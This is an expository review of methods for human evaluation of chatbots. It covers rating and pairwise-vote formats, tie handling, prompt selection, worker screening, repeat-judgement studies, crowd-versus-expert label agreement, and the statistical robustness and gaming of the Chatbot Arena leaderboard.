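*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four answer formats. Forty workers used each format to judge three chatbots' replies in 50 conversations. One group rated each reply from 1 to 6. Two groups gave each reply any number from 0 to 999, relative to a human reply whose score was fixed at 100 for one group and calculated by a program for the other. The last group ranked the three replies from best to worst.

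| Format | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale from 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 33 minutes |
| Open scale, human reply scored 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 42.8 minutes |
| Open scale, human reply scored by a program | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43 minutes |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 32.5 minutes |

Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was higher with both open scales than with ranking, though the scales took about ten minutes longer. This is evidence that comparing is not always more reliable than scoring.

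Ranking has a built-in disadvantage on this measure. Every set of three replies gets one first, one second and one third place, even if all three are excellent. Scores can also show that the replies in one conversation were better than those in another. Agreement about this raises the correlation but is irrelevant to which chatbot is best. The same issue arises with kappa.

The anchor may also have made workers more consistent without making them more discerning. The correlation between a reply's readability and its coherence was 0.79 with the fixed anchor but only 0.1 on the ordinary scale. Workers with an anchor may have settled on one number and used it for both questions. Santhanam and Shaikh also suspect an anchoring effect. Their study provides little evidence about pairwise votes because it covers only two qualities, omits overall preference, and didn't ask any group to choose between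 two replies.

It also isn't clear how well a single worker did. The correlations mostly fall when Santhanam and Shaikh split the 40 workers into smaller groups, which suggests that each correlation describes the average of all 40. If so, a correlation of 0.75 for 40 workers corresponds to only about 0.07 for one.

Li and colleagues compared their votes with ratings from earlier papers. On the question of who was more engaging, the ratings showed significant differences in five of nine pairings, votes on chats with people in three, and votes on self-chats in all nine. On a second task, where the speakers discussed a topic in depth, votes on chats with people showed eight significant differences and ratings showed six. The ratings came from different workers and sample sizes, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the format, but they do show that votes on chats with people aren't always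 more sensitive than ratings.

### Ties and shades of preference

Researchers can also give voters more options in a pairwise comparison. *Command A* describes a five-point question, from "much better" for one response through a tie to "much better" for the other. Merging the stronger and weaker preferences for each response didn't change the ranking of models, but offering both helped annotators feel confident in their answers. The annotators scored each response separately before voting, which may have influenced their votes.

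The finer scale can help researchers find unreliable labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a similar question for chatbots that remember their users. When some participants judged the same pairs again three days later, their "slightly better" answers were less consistent than their "much better" ones. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the stronger preferences. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the close comparisons, which are the hardest to judge.

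None of these studies randomly assigned people to vote with or without a tie button, so they don't show how people who would have chosen a tie would vote without that option. Researchers have instead had to look at when people use the button. In Wilson Lee's analysis of pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% for pairs with nearly equal win rates, as one would expect if ties mean that two models are equally good.

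*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that how hard or subjective a question was predicted ties better than how close the two models' ratings were. If a question is very easy, for example, two models of quite different ability may both answer it well. Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. Ignoring ties in these updates made predictions of later results, including ties, 1 to 3% more accurate in relative terms.

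The two findings are compatible. Closely matched chatbots tie more often on average, but whether a particular vote is a tie depends more on the prompt than on how closely the chatbots are matched. A single tie is therefore weak evidence that two chatbots are equally good.

### The choice of prompts

Lee and colleagues' ChatEval study compared the same systems on several sets of 200 prompts. It tested four of the chatbots on three of these sets, which gives six pairs to compare on each set. All six differences were significant on the prompts containing three turns of conversation, three were significant on the questions from Vinyals and Le, and two were significant on the messages from Twitter.

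The choice of prompts can also change which chatbot wins. DialoGPT beat a chatbot called Controllable by 58% of the votes to 18% on the 200 questions, but lost to it by 25% to 18% on the three-turn prompts. Both results were significant. More workers wouldn't have resolved this conflict, because the two sets of prompts test different abilities.

Sedoc and Ungar used item response theory to find out which prompts are worth the money. If u is the net score of the three votes on prompt j, the model gives the probability that u is at least c:

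P(u ≥ c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼ(θ − bⱼc))).

Here θ is the difference in quality between the two chatbots, and bⱼc is the difference at which a score of c or more has a 50% probability. αⱼ measures how well the prompt discriminates between the chatbots. If θ rises from half a unit below bⱼc to half a unit above it, that probability rises from 27% to 73% when αⱼ is 2, but only from 48% to 52% when αⱼ is 0.2. Votes on a prompt with such a low αⱼ therefore provide almost no information about the difference in quality.

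A prompt can be useless for comparing chatbots because almost any reply is acceptable. In one of their examples, one speaker asks whether something was useful, the other says yes, and the first replies "Ok". Other prompts only work for chatbots of a certain standard. "My name is david. what is my name?" can expose a weak chatbot, but two strong ones will both answer correctly. A question about the purpose of being intelligent is more likely to separate them.

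To test the method, Sedoc and Ungar chose prompts using 19 chatbot comparisons and applied them to a twentieth. The best 100 of the 200 questions gave the same standard error as the full set, while 100 random ones did clearly worse. For a set of 1,000 prompts from film dialogue, 150 were enough. The chatbots in the twentieth comparison had often appeared in the other 19, so the test doesn't show that the chosen prompts would suit a new generation of systems.

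Selecting prompts can also inflate the better chatbot's win rate, because it removes many prompts on which the two do equally well.

### Catching careless workers

Lee and colleagues found significant differences on the 200 questions in 28 of 44 pairings of their ten systems, although kappas were only 0.1 to 0.5. Two of the ten systems were sets of human replies. A few bad workers are a greater threat to the result when a contest is close, as it was between Blender and ConvAI2, where 54 choices were clearly wrong.

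ConvAI2 had 37% of the votes in that contest, Blender had 35%, and the rest were ties. The p-value was 0.35, so the lead was not good evidence that ConvAI2 was better. The 54 choices are about 9% of the 600 votes. If they were all for ConvAI2, removing them would put it behind by 168 votes to 210, instead of ahead by 222 to 210.

But Lee and colleagues read through these votes because the result looked odd. Researchers who look for bad votes only when an expected winner loses will tend to confirm their expectations. It would be fairer to set a rule before seeing the result and remove every vote, sensible or not, from any worker who breaks it.

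Sedoc and Ungar's correlation filter was such a rule. Their *Appendix for Item Response Theory for Human Efficient Evaluation of Chatbots* gives the cut-off as a correlation of 0.05 and reports that keeping the workers below it would have raised the standard error by only 10%. The rule needs many votes per worker. If people agree as little as in the invented example and each judges only ten items, it would remove about a third of the careful workers by chance and keep almost half of those who click at random. It also removes people with unusual tastes, so the remaining votes show more agreement than there is among the public.

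Control questions avoid this problem because they have a known answer. Li and colleagues began each worker's task with a comparison between a human and a weak chatbot, and removed anyone who preferred the chatbot. They found that one control question was a reasonable compromise between cost and noise. But someone who clicks at random between two options passes half the time. If 20% of workers do this and all the others pass, random clickers still make up 11% of those who remain. Only about 3% of random clickers would pass five control questions.

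*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) used ratings instead of votes, with a stricter check on workers. Each worker chatted with six systems and rated every conversation on seven statements, using a scale from 0 to 100. One of the six was a deliberately broken chatbot that picked replies at random and replaced some of the words in them. The researchers kept only workers who scored it significantly lower than the real chatbots. This check catches people who give everything a high score, and it doesn't require workers to agree with each other.

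In the first run, 173 of 249 workers (69%) passed, and in a second run, 139 of 248 (56%) did. Those who failed the first run had spent slightly longer on each conversation than those who passed (7.0 minutes against 6.5), so requiring a minimum time wouldn't have caught them. Santhanam and Shaikh also found that slower workers agreed less in three of their four formats, but their slower groups were smaller, which by itself lowers a group's reliability.

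After this filtering, the average scores of ten systems in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. A correlation this high is easier to achieve when some systems are much better than others, as they were here. Significance tests gave the same conclusion in both runs for 82% of the 45 pairs of systems, so about eight pairs had a different result the second time. Ji and colleagues show that well-screened ratings can give a stable ranking, but they didn't run a pairwise vote with the same screening, so their study doesn't show whether ratings or pairwise votes are better.

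Researchers also ask workers to explain their votes, partly to make them think. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how reliable such explanations are. Fifty people recruited through Prolific chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the incorrect response they had rejected as "specific and accurate".

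A fluent reason for a vote is weak evidence that the voter had a firm preference. But these results don't show that the original votes were arbitrary, since participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, and some of their justifications still matched the response they had really chosen. In the same study, participants agreed with the existing labels of a public preference dataset only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

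### Workers who ask an AI

A newer worry is that workers may have a chatbot do the task. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers in language and related subjects. Of these, 44% had seen signs of this in their crowdsourced data. Most of that group had expected it, but half hadn't known what precautions to take. The 44% is a share of researchers, not of workers, and researchers with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

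The survey was about written answers, which researchers most often check for a typical AI style or for suspiciously fast work. Votes can't be checked for style. If many workers paste the two responses into the same chatbot and copy its choice, they will agree with each other more than usual, so kappa may go up. They would also pass most control questions. The study would then report the chatbot's preferences as those of the public.

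Blocking copy and paste makes it harder for workers to use AI, but it doesn't guarantee good work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 165 online workers in the United States sorted texts into categories, with copying and pasting disabled and several checks for bots. The workers still agreed less with the original human coders than language models did. Workers who copied a model's answers should have matched the coders better, so widespread use of AI is unlikely to explain the low agreement. Carelessness or a lack of training is more plausible. However, the task had agreed categories, so the result doesn't show that a language model would be a better guide than workers to which chatbot people like.

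## Studies that have the same items judged again

Researchers take a majority label for A to mean that most people prefer A's reply to that prompt. If that is true, asking again should give the same label. An agreement coefficient estimates how repeatable the labels are from a single round of votes. Having the same items judged again tests this directly, whether by the same people later, by other people, or by another annotator pool.

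These repeats measure different things. Suppose 60% of the votes on an item go to A and 40% to B. All the voters might be undecided, each with a 60% chance of choosing A each time, or 60% of people might always choose A and the rest always B. Two different people agree 52% of the time in both cases (0.6² + 0.4²), so one round of votes on that item can't distinguish them. If the same people vote again, undecided voters repeat their own vote only 52% of the time, while those with fixed preferences always do.

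### The same person, three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, but for one it could use personal facts about the participant. Ten people came back after three days and judged 75 of these pairs again, without seeing their earlier votes.

| First vote | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
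| --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Each vote is compared only with the same person's earlier vote, so differences in taste between people can't explain the changes. The 32% rate of change is somewhat higher than the 25% rate of self-contradiction that Xu and Jurgens cite for other language tasks. The 32% includes people who moved from a preference to a tie, which is a smaller change than switching sides.

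Leaving ties aside, if each vote has an 80% chance of matching the person's usual preference, two votes by the same person on the same pair will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A repeat rate of 68% therefore doesn't mean that 32% of the votes are mistakes. The rate would also be 68% if people had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. Researchers would need at least four votes per person on each pair to distinguish these cases. A program that knew everyone's usual preferences would correctly predict 80% of the votes in the first case, but only 68% in the second.

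With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval is about 57% to 77%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the votes coming from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17), though the researchers relied on it to choose their test data.

While *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked what people liked, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked them to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. It repeated some pairs after a long delay, with the order reversed. Of 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 were identical and the other eight differed by one point. People may be more consistent when they describe two texts than when they choose between them, but the two studies are too small and too different to establish that. Reversing the order is a good idea in any case, because otherwise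 someone who always votes for the response on the left looks perfectly consistent.

### Everyone judges every item

Researchers can also have every member of a group judge every item, which they call a full-overlap design. In most crowdsourced studies, each worker sees different items, so individual workers are hard to compare. With full overlap, differences between two people's totals can't come from the items they judged.

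In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 100 university students each judged all 400 pairs. Each pair contained two answers to a question from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit, one written by a real user and one by AI. The students chose the answer they would rather like or endorse, which gave 40,000 votes. The AI answers came from three methods, and the majority of students preferred them on 60% to 67% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, averaged over all pairs of students, was 0.67, 0.76 and 0.73 for the three methods.

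These kappas mean that two students chose the same answer roughly 84% to 89% of the time. If every pair divided the students 91 to 9, which gives about 84% agreement, the majority of three random students would match the majority of all 100 on 98% of the pairs. With agreement this high, the extra votes also made the win rates only slightly more precise. For the first method, the AI answers won 60.4% of 134 pairs, with a 95% interval from 52% to 68%.

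*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used the same design and found almost no agreement. Seven students of English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, read 60 pairs of AI-written short stories and had to pick the one they preferred in each pair. One story came from a model trained to reason at length and the other from an older or simpler model. On average, two readers agreed on 51.9% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04. The readers also compared the stories on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, with alphas from 0.02 to 0.19.

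Majority labels are unreliable at this level of agreement. If the pool of readers is split 60:40 on every pair, two readers will agree 52% of the time, as they did here. A panel of seven would then pick the response that most of the pool prefers on 71% of pairs, and a second panel of seven would reach the same majority as the first on only 59%.

*Too Good to Be Real?* compared real forum answers with AI answers, which usually differ a great deal in style. The other study compared pairs of stories that two capable models wrote from the same premise. An earlier study of the same five qualities included stories by people and by weaker models, and its averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60, against about 0.27 for the average of five readers in the newer story study. Low agreement can therefore mean that the outputs are close in quality, and the students in *Too Good to Be Real?* weren't necessarily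 better judges. They all came from one university, and each made 800 judgements because they also had to say which answer looked more human. The paper's description of the procedure mentions no attention checks.

If voters can choose a tie, a second vote can differ from the first without contradicting it. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people judged the same pairs of research ideas. They gave the same answer 44.0% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time, so most of their disagreements involved a tie.

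### Crowd workers and experts

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested whether it matters which pool of annotators researchers hire. The main data came from MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Few other collections allow this test. In PRISM, for example, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people judge the same item.

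In MultiPref, the two experts on an item gave different answers 50.1% of the time. Miranda and colleagues, who presented MultiPref in a 2024 paper, had assumed "no variability in intra-group annotators" (as quoted by Jha), meaning that experts vote like other experts and crowd workers like other crowd workers.

Each pool has only two votes, so every such split leaves it without a majority. Jha therefore looks first at the 2,885 items (27.6%) where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowd's label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these items. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items (about 265), and in the remaining disagreements one pool chose a winner and the other a tie.

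To use all 10,461 items, researchers need a rule for split pools:

| If a pool's two votes differ | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose A if either person did, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose B if either person did, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
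| Choose A if either person did, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The rules can make the two pools conflict even when most of the voters agree. Suppose that one expert votes for A and the other for B, and that both crowd workers vote for B. Under the first rule, which Jha used for the leaderboard, the experts' label is A. The pools then have opposite winners, although three of the four people chose B. If a split counts as a tie instead, the only reversals left are those where both pools were unanimous. These are the same 265 or so items as before, so the 2.5% and the 9.2% are the same reversals divided by different totals.

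The last rule changes the order of 4 of the 15 pairs of models. Jha attributes this to a skew in the data, where voters chose B 1.78 times as often as A. But a skew alone shouldn't change the order, because a rule that favours A would help all the models about equally if each had appeared equally often on both sides. Some models probably appeared on one side more often than others.

The reversals also don't show how much the choice of pool matters, because the analysis has no control group. Two pairs of voters from the same pool would sometimes reverse each other too. If everyone belonged to one pool that split 82:18 on every item and never voted for a tie, two random pairs of voters would both be unanimous on about half of the items, and they would name opposite winners on 9% of those items. Jha's result for crowd workers and experts is almost exactly the same.

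MultiPref's pools of crowd workers and experts may also have been quite similar. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 189 annotators came from Prolific and that the collectors judged expertise by education. On MT-Bench, Jha compared the benchmark's own authors with recruited experts. The two groups gave different labels in 30.5% of 246 comparable cases and chose opposite winners in 8.5%. Both groups were knowledgeable, yet they contradicted each other about as often as crowd workers and experts did on MultiPref.

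The models' win rates are better evidence of a pool effect. They shifted by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points when crowd labels replaced expert labels, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the six models appeared equally often, each was in about 3,500 comparisons, and random differences between the two sets of labels would produce shifts of only about one point. The pools therefore probably differ slightly, though the habits of a few busy workers could also contribute to the shifts. Three language-model judges agreed slightly more often with the crowd than with the experts.

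Wu's participants judged an existing dataset again years later. They agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, less than the 63% agreement that the dataset's creators had reported between their own researchers and the original crowd workers. The lower figure could be due to the new pool of participants or to Wu's selection of pairs, which left out long responses.

### How safe is the ranking?

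The crowd and the experts put the six models in MultiPref in exactly the same order. But six models far apart would keep their order under almost any change of pool, so Jha estimates what would happen on a larger leaderboard. The calculation works roughly like this:

1. Two neighbouring models swap places if the change of pool helps the lower one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points.
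2. The six models cover a range of about 20 points. Spread evenly, six models are 4.0 points apart and ten are 2.2 points apart.
3. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, each neighbouring pair has about a 6% chance of swapping at a gap of 4.0 points and a 20% chance at 2.2 points.
4. Six models have five neighbouring pairs, and the chance that at least one of them swaps is 0.28. Ten models have nine pairs, and the chance is 0.86. For 20 models it is 0.9997.

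This assumes that the models are evenly spaced, that their shifts are independent, and that shifts measured on six models are typical of other models. It also treats the swaps as independent, although neighbouring pairs share a model.

Jha supports the first figure with a bootstrap, in which at least one model changed places in 28% of the resamples. The match between the two figures looks like a coincidence. The real gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping, and the same calculation gives about a 60% chance of at least one swap among the six models. The bootstrap varied the prompts but kept the same voters, so it doesn't measure the effect of hiring a different pool of voters.

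Other simplifications make the estimates too high. Part of the 1.9-point standard deviation comes from chance in who voted, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Without that part, the estimate for ten models falls to about 0.8. A single swap is also a minor change, because two models 0.8 points apart are practically tied, and a leaderboard with error bars would show that. The exact probabilities mean little, but a stable ranking of six models is still only weak evidence that a crowded leaderboard would keep its order after a change of pool, and it is no evidence that the labels on single items are reliable.

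### Error, ambiguity or taste

Xu and Jurgens divide the causes of disagreement into three groups: the data, such as an ambiguous prompt; the task, such as a vague question or a confusing page; and the annotators, who have different preferences and make mistakes. The causes interact, since a vague question leaves more room for personal taste. For each cause, they ask whether the variation is random or systematic, in which case a model could learn it.

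*Diverging Preferences* studies the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. It counts a comparison as divergent if people preferred different responses and at least one preference was strong. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons were divergent, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons, some people found one response significantly better and others found the other significantly better.

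The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 divergent examples per dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 new examples from each. One example could have several causes:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
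| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Technical difficulty of the response | 10% | 10% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other 53, so people might understandably disagree about which is better. Another prompt was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

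Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. They can't establish this with their method, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the voters. If a worker clicks at random on the necklace question, the disagreement still looks like one about length. The researchers also didn't label comparisons on which people agreed. Responses may differ in length just as often in those comparisons, in which case length explains little of the disagreement. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the chatbots' responses, which some voters may have missed or forgiven. The three researchers agreed moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

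The short-story study has stronger evidence that people differ systematically. One of its seven readers preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of the pairs and another in only 36.7%. Chance can hardly explain the gap, because both people read the same 60 pairs and the standard error of each figure is about six points. In 12 of the study's 18 statistical models, there was more variation between readers than between pairs.

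Their other arguments are weaker. All seven readers agreed on three pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that people could recognise a clear difference in quality. But seven people choosing at random would agree on about one pair in 60. For six of the readers, the overall vote also matched the vote on one of the five specific qualities well, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.83, which random clicking wouldn't produce. However, the readers answered all six questions on the same page, so an arbitrary first impression could have influenced every answer. The study didn't ask anyone to judge a pair twice.

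A systematic difference isn't necessarily a difference in taste either. A reader who always misses factual errors will vote consistently, and so will one who always reads an ambiguous prompt in the same way. Researchers need a different kind of repeat for each of these possibilities:

| What they repeat | What it separates |
| --- | --- |
| The same person votes again, with the order reversed | Settled preferences from slips, indifference and position bias |
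| Several people judge every item | Personal leanings from random variation |
| Another pool votes, and so does a second group from the first pool | An effect of the pool from the difference between any two groups |
| People vote again after the researchers clarify the prompt | Ambiguity from taste |
| People vote again after someone points out the factual errors | Overlooked mistakes from taste |

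None of the studies above used the last two designs, and none measured how often people agree with themselves and with others on the same items. A study like the invented example could add that comparison with 150 votes on top of the original 600, by having the three workers on 50 of the 200 items vote again a week later. In that example, two different workers agreed 49% of the time. If workers repeat their own votes only slightly more often than that, most of the disagreement comes from variation in each worker's own votes, and extra votes will average it out. If they repeat 90% of their votes, the workers see the responses differently, and extra votes will only measure more precisely how opinion is divided.

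## Votes on a live public platform

In most of the studies so far, researchers recruited the voters, chose the prompts and collected several votes per item. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is instead a free public website where visitors enter their own prompts. Its data are observations of a running service, whose voters, prompts and models all change from month to month.

A visitor types a message and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A or B, or clicks "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, on more than 50 models. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns.

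Normally only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the video leaderboards were the first to allow several votes on the same pair, but they stopped doing so in March 2026. With only one vote per item, researchers cannot determine a majority label, calculate kappa, or distinguish a mistaken vote from an unusual preference.

This is a good use of votes for ranking whole systems, because a vote on a new prompt adds more information than another vote on an old one. The models in the 2024 data averaged about 8,000 votes each. With that many decisive votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with almost 8 points for the 156 decisive labels in the invented example.

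### From single votes to ranks

Models on Arena face different opponents, so raw win rates aren't comparable. Chiang and colleagues instead fit a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a single strength for each system. They also proposed choosing the pairs for which another vote would narrow the confidence intervals most. In their simulation, this cut the votes needed from 6,800 to 4,400 for estimating every pair's win rate, but saved only about 5% for estimating strengths. They divided each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so that frequently shown pairs wouldn't dominate the result.

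One strength per model is a simplification, and the usual standard errors are only correct if the simplification is true. Chiang and colleagues therefore use "sandwich" standard errors. For N votes with equal weights, the variance of the estimated strengths is

V = H⁻¹GH⁻¹ / N.

H measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the strengths move away from their best values. G measures how much votes vary in how far, and in which direction, each would shift the strengths. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, G equals H and the formula reduces to the usual H⁻¹ / N. If the model is wrong, G still reflects the variation in the actual votes, so the intervals cover the strengths that would fit best with unlimited votes from the same source, even if no strengths fit well.

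The intervals don't account for who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers, and more votes from the same kind of people won't make the sample representative of the public. The formula also treats votes as independent, although users cast 2.7 votes each on average.

The 2024 paper turns intervals into ranks by counting. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The paper widens the intervals so that all of them hold at once with the stated confidence. This rule gives each model the best rank that its interval allows. In November 2025, Arena began to publish a raw rank, based only on the score, next to a spread from the best to the worst possible rank. Here is how both methods would treat four invented models:

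| Model | Score | Interval | Rank under the 2024 rule | Raw rank | Rank spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1500 | 1495 to 1505 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1494 | 1488 to 1500 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1486 | 1482 to 1490 | 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 1470 | 1465 to 1475 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Arena defines two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition A and C are tied, because either could be second, even though A's whole interval is above C's. Scores and their intervals are better than rank spreads for comparing two particular models.

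### The check against experts

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes on a random sample of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They looked up facts and took three to five minutes per comparison. The crowd agreed with the experts on 72% to 83% of the comparisons. The experts agreed with each other on 79.4% of the comparisons with one of the weaker models and 89.8% with the other.

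Those figures look high, but GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons whoever judged them. It got 76% to 81% of the crowd's votes and 82% to 89% of the experts'. The table therefore compares the reported agreement with the level expected by chance, assuming that every vote names a winner:

| Who is compared | Agreement, Llama-2-13B as opponent | Expected by chance | Agreement, GPT-3.5-Turbo as opponent | Expected by chance |
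| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

The crowd agreed with the first expert slightly less often than chance predicts in one pairing and only modestly more often in the other. With 160 items, the agreement figures have margins of error of about five to seven points. Because one answer dominates the sample, as in *PairPref*, it provides little evidence about the exceptions.

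In the sample, the crowd and the experts prefer the same system, but its lead is smaller among the crowd. Random clicking alone could explain the smaller lead if it made up about 18% of the votes in one pairing and 27% in the other, and the remaining voters shared the experts' preferences. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Some of it could also be legitimate disagreement, since the person who wrote a prompt knows better than a graduate student what they wanted from it. A test with such unequal opponents doesn't show whether the crowd and experts would agree on two nearly equal models, which is the usual situation at the top of the leaderboard.

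### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. The approximation can miss a fragile ranking, but refitting confirms every change the method reports.

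Removing two votes (0.003%) from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In the two removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A loss to a much lower-ranked model reduces a model's score more than a loss to an equal. Tamara Broderick, senior author of the study that reported this result, says in MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that such voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

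The result is less alarming when confidence intervals are considered, because two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are practically tied. When Huang and colleagues used a ranking based on these intervals, in which several models can share first place, they had to remove 29 votes to change the group at the top. When they removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77% of 100 runs. When they removed a random 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97%.

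More votes don't necessarily make a ranking robust in this sense, according to the abstract of a keynote on the same work, also called *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Suppose A beats B by 51% to 49%. With 10,000 votes, removing 200 of A's votes erases the lead. With a million, it takes 20,000, which is still 2%. The lead is then 20 standard errors and can't be due to chance, but the conclusion would still change if 2% of the votes were bad and all favoured A.

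The most robust dataset was MT-Bench, where Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.74%) to change the ranking. They suggest that its expert voters and carefully written questions helped. But MT-Bench covers only six models, while Chatbot Arena had dozens, and models with adjacent ranks are more likely to be almost equal when more models are ranked. The comparison therefore doesn't show that expert voters would make Arena's ranking more stable.

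Rigged votes are a separate danger, and Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred of them among 1.7 million votes could change the top ranks. Chiang and colleagues had tested a filter for suspicious voters on 25 normal users and 25 suspicious users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the suspicious users and wrongly flagged one normal user. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

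### Private tests and unequal data

Companies can also improve their rank by choosing which model to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of two million comparisons and counted 27 unnamed models from Meta on the main leaderboard in the months before the company released Llama 4. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which also had models on Arena.

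A company that tests many versions and publishes the best can gain from luck alone. Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. On LMArena's scale, 17 points correspond to a win rate of 52.4%. LMArena, which has since shortened its name to Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise.

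That's correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A company that can keep the higher of two such noisy scores gains about six points on average without improving its model. With 27 identical models, it would gain about 22 points.

The two sides disagree much more about the typical size of the effect. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, a company could gain 50 to 100 points by testing 10 or 20 versions. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this advantage to disappear as new votes come in.

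New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a version that Arena's visitors really prefer. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena sees it as a benefit if its votes help companies find their best model. That benefit depends on Arena's visitors wanting the same things as everyone else who will use the model.

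In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for human preference, not the version it released for general use, so the ranking did not necessarily apply to the model people could download. Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in the debate, reports that the tuned version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't give the time, though one odd reply doesn't show how good the model was in general.

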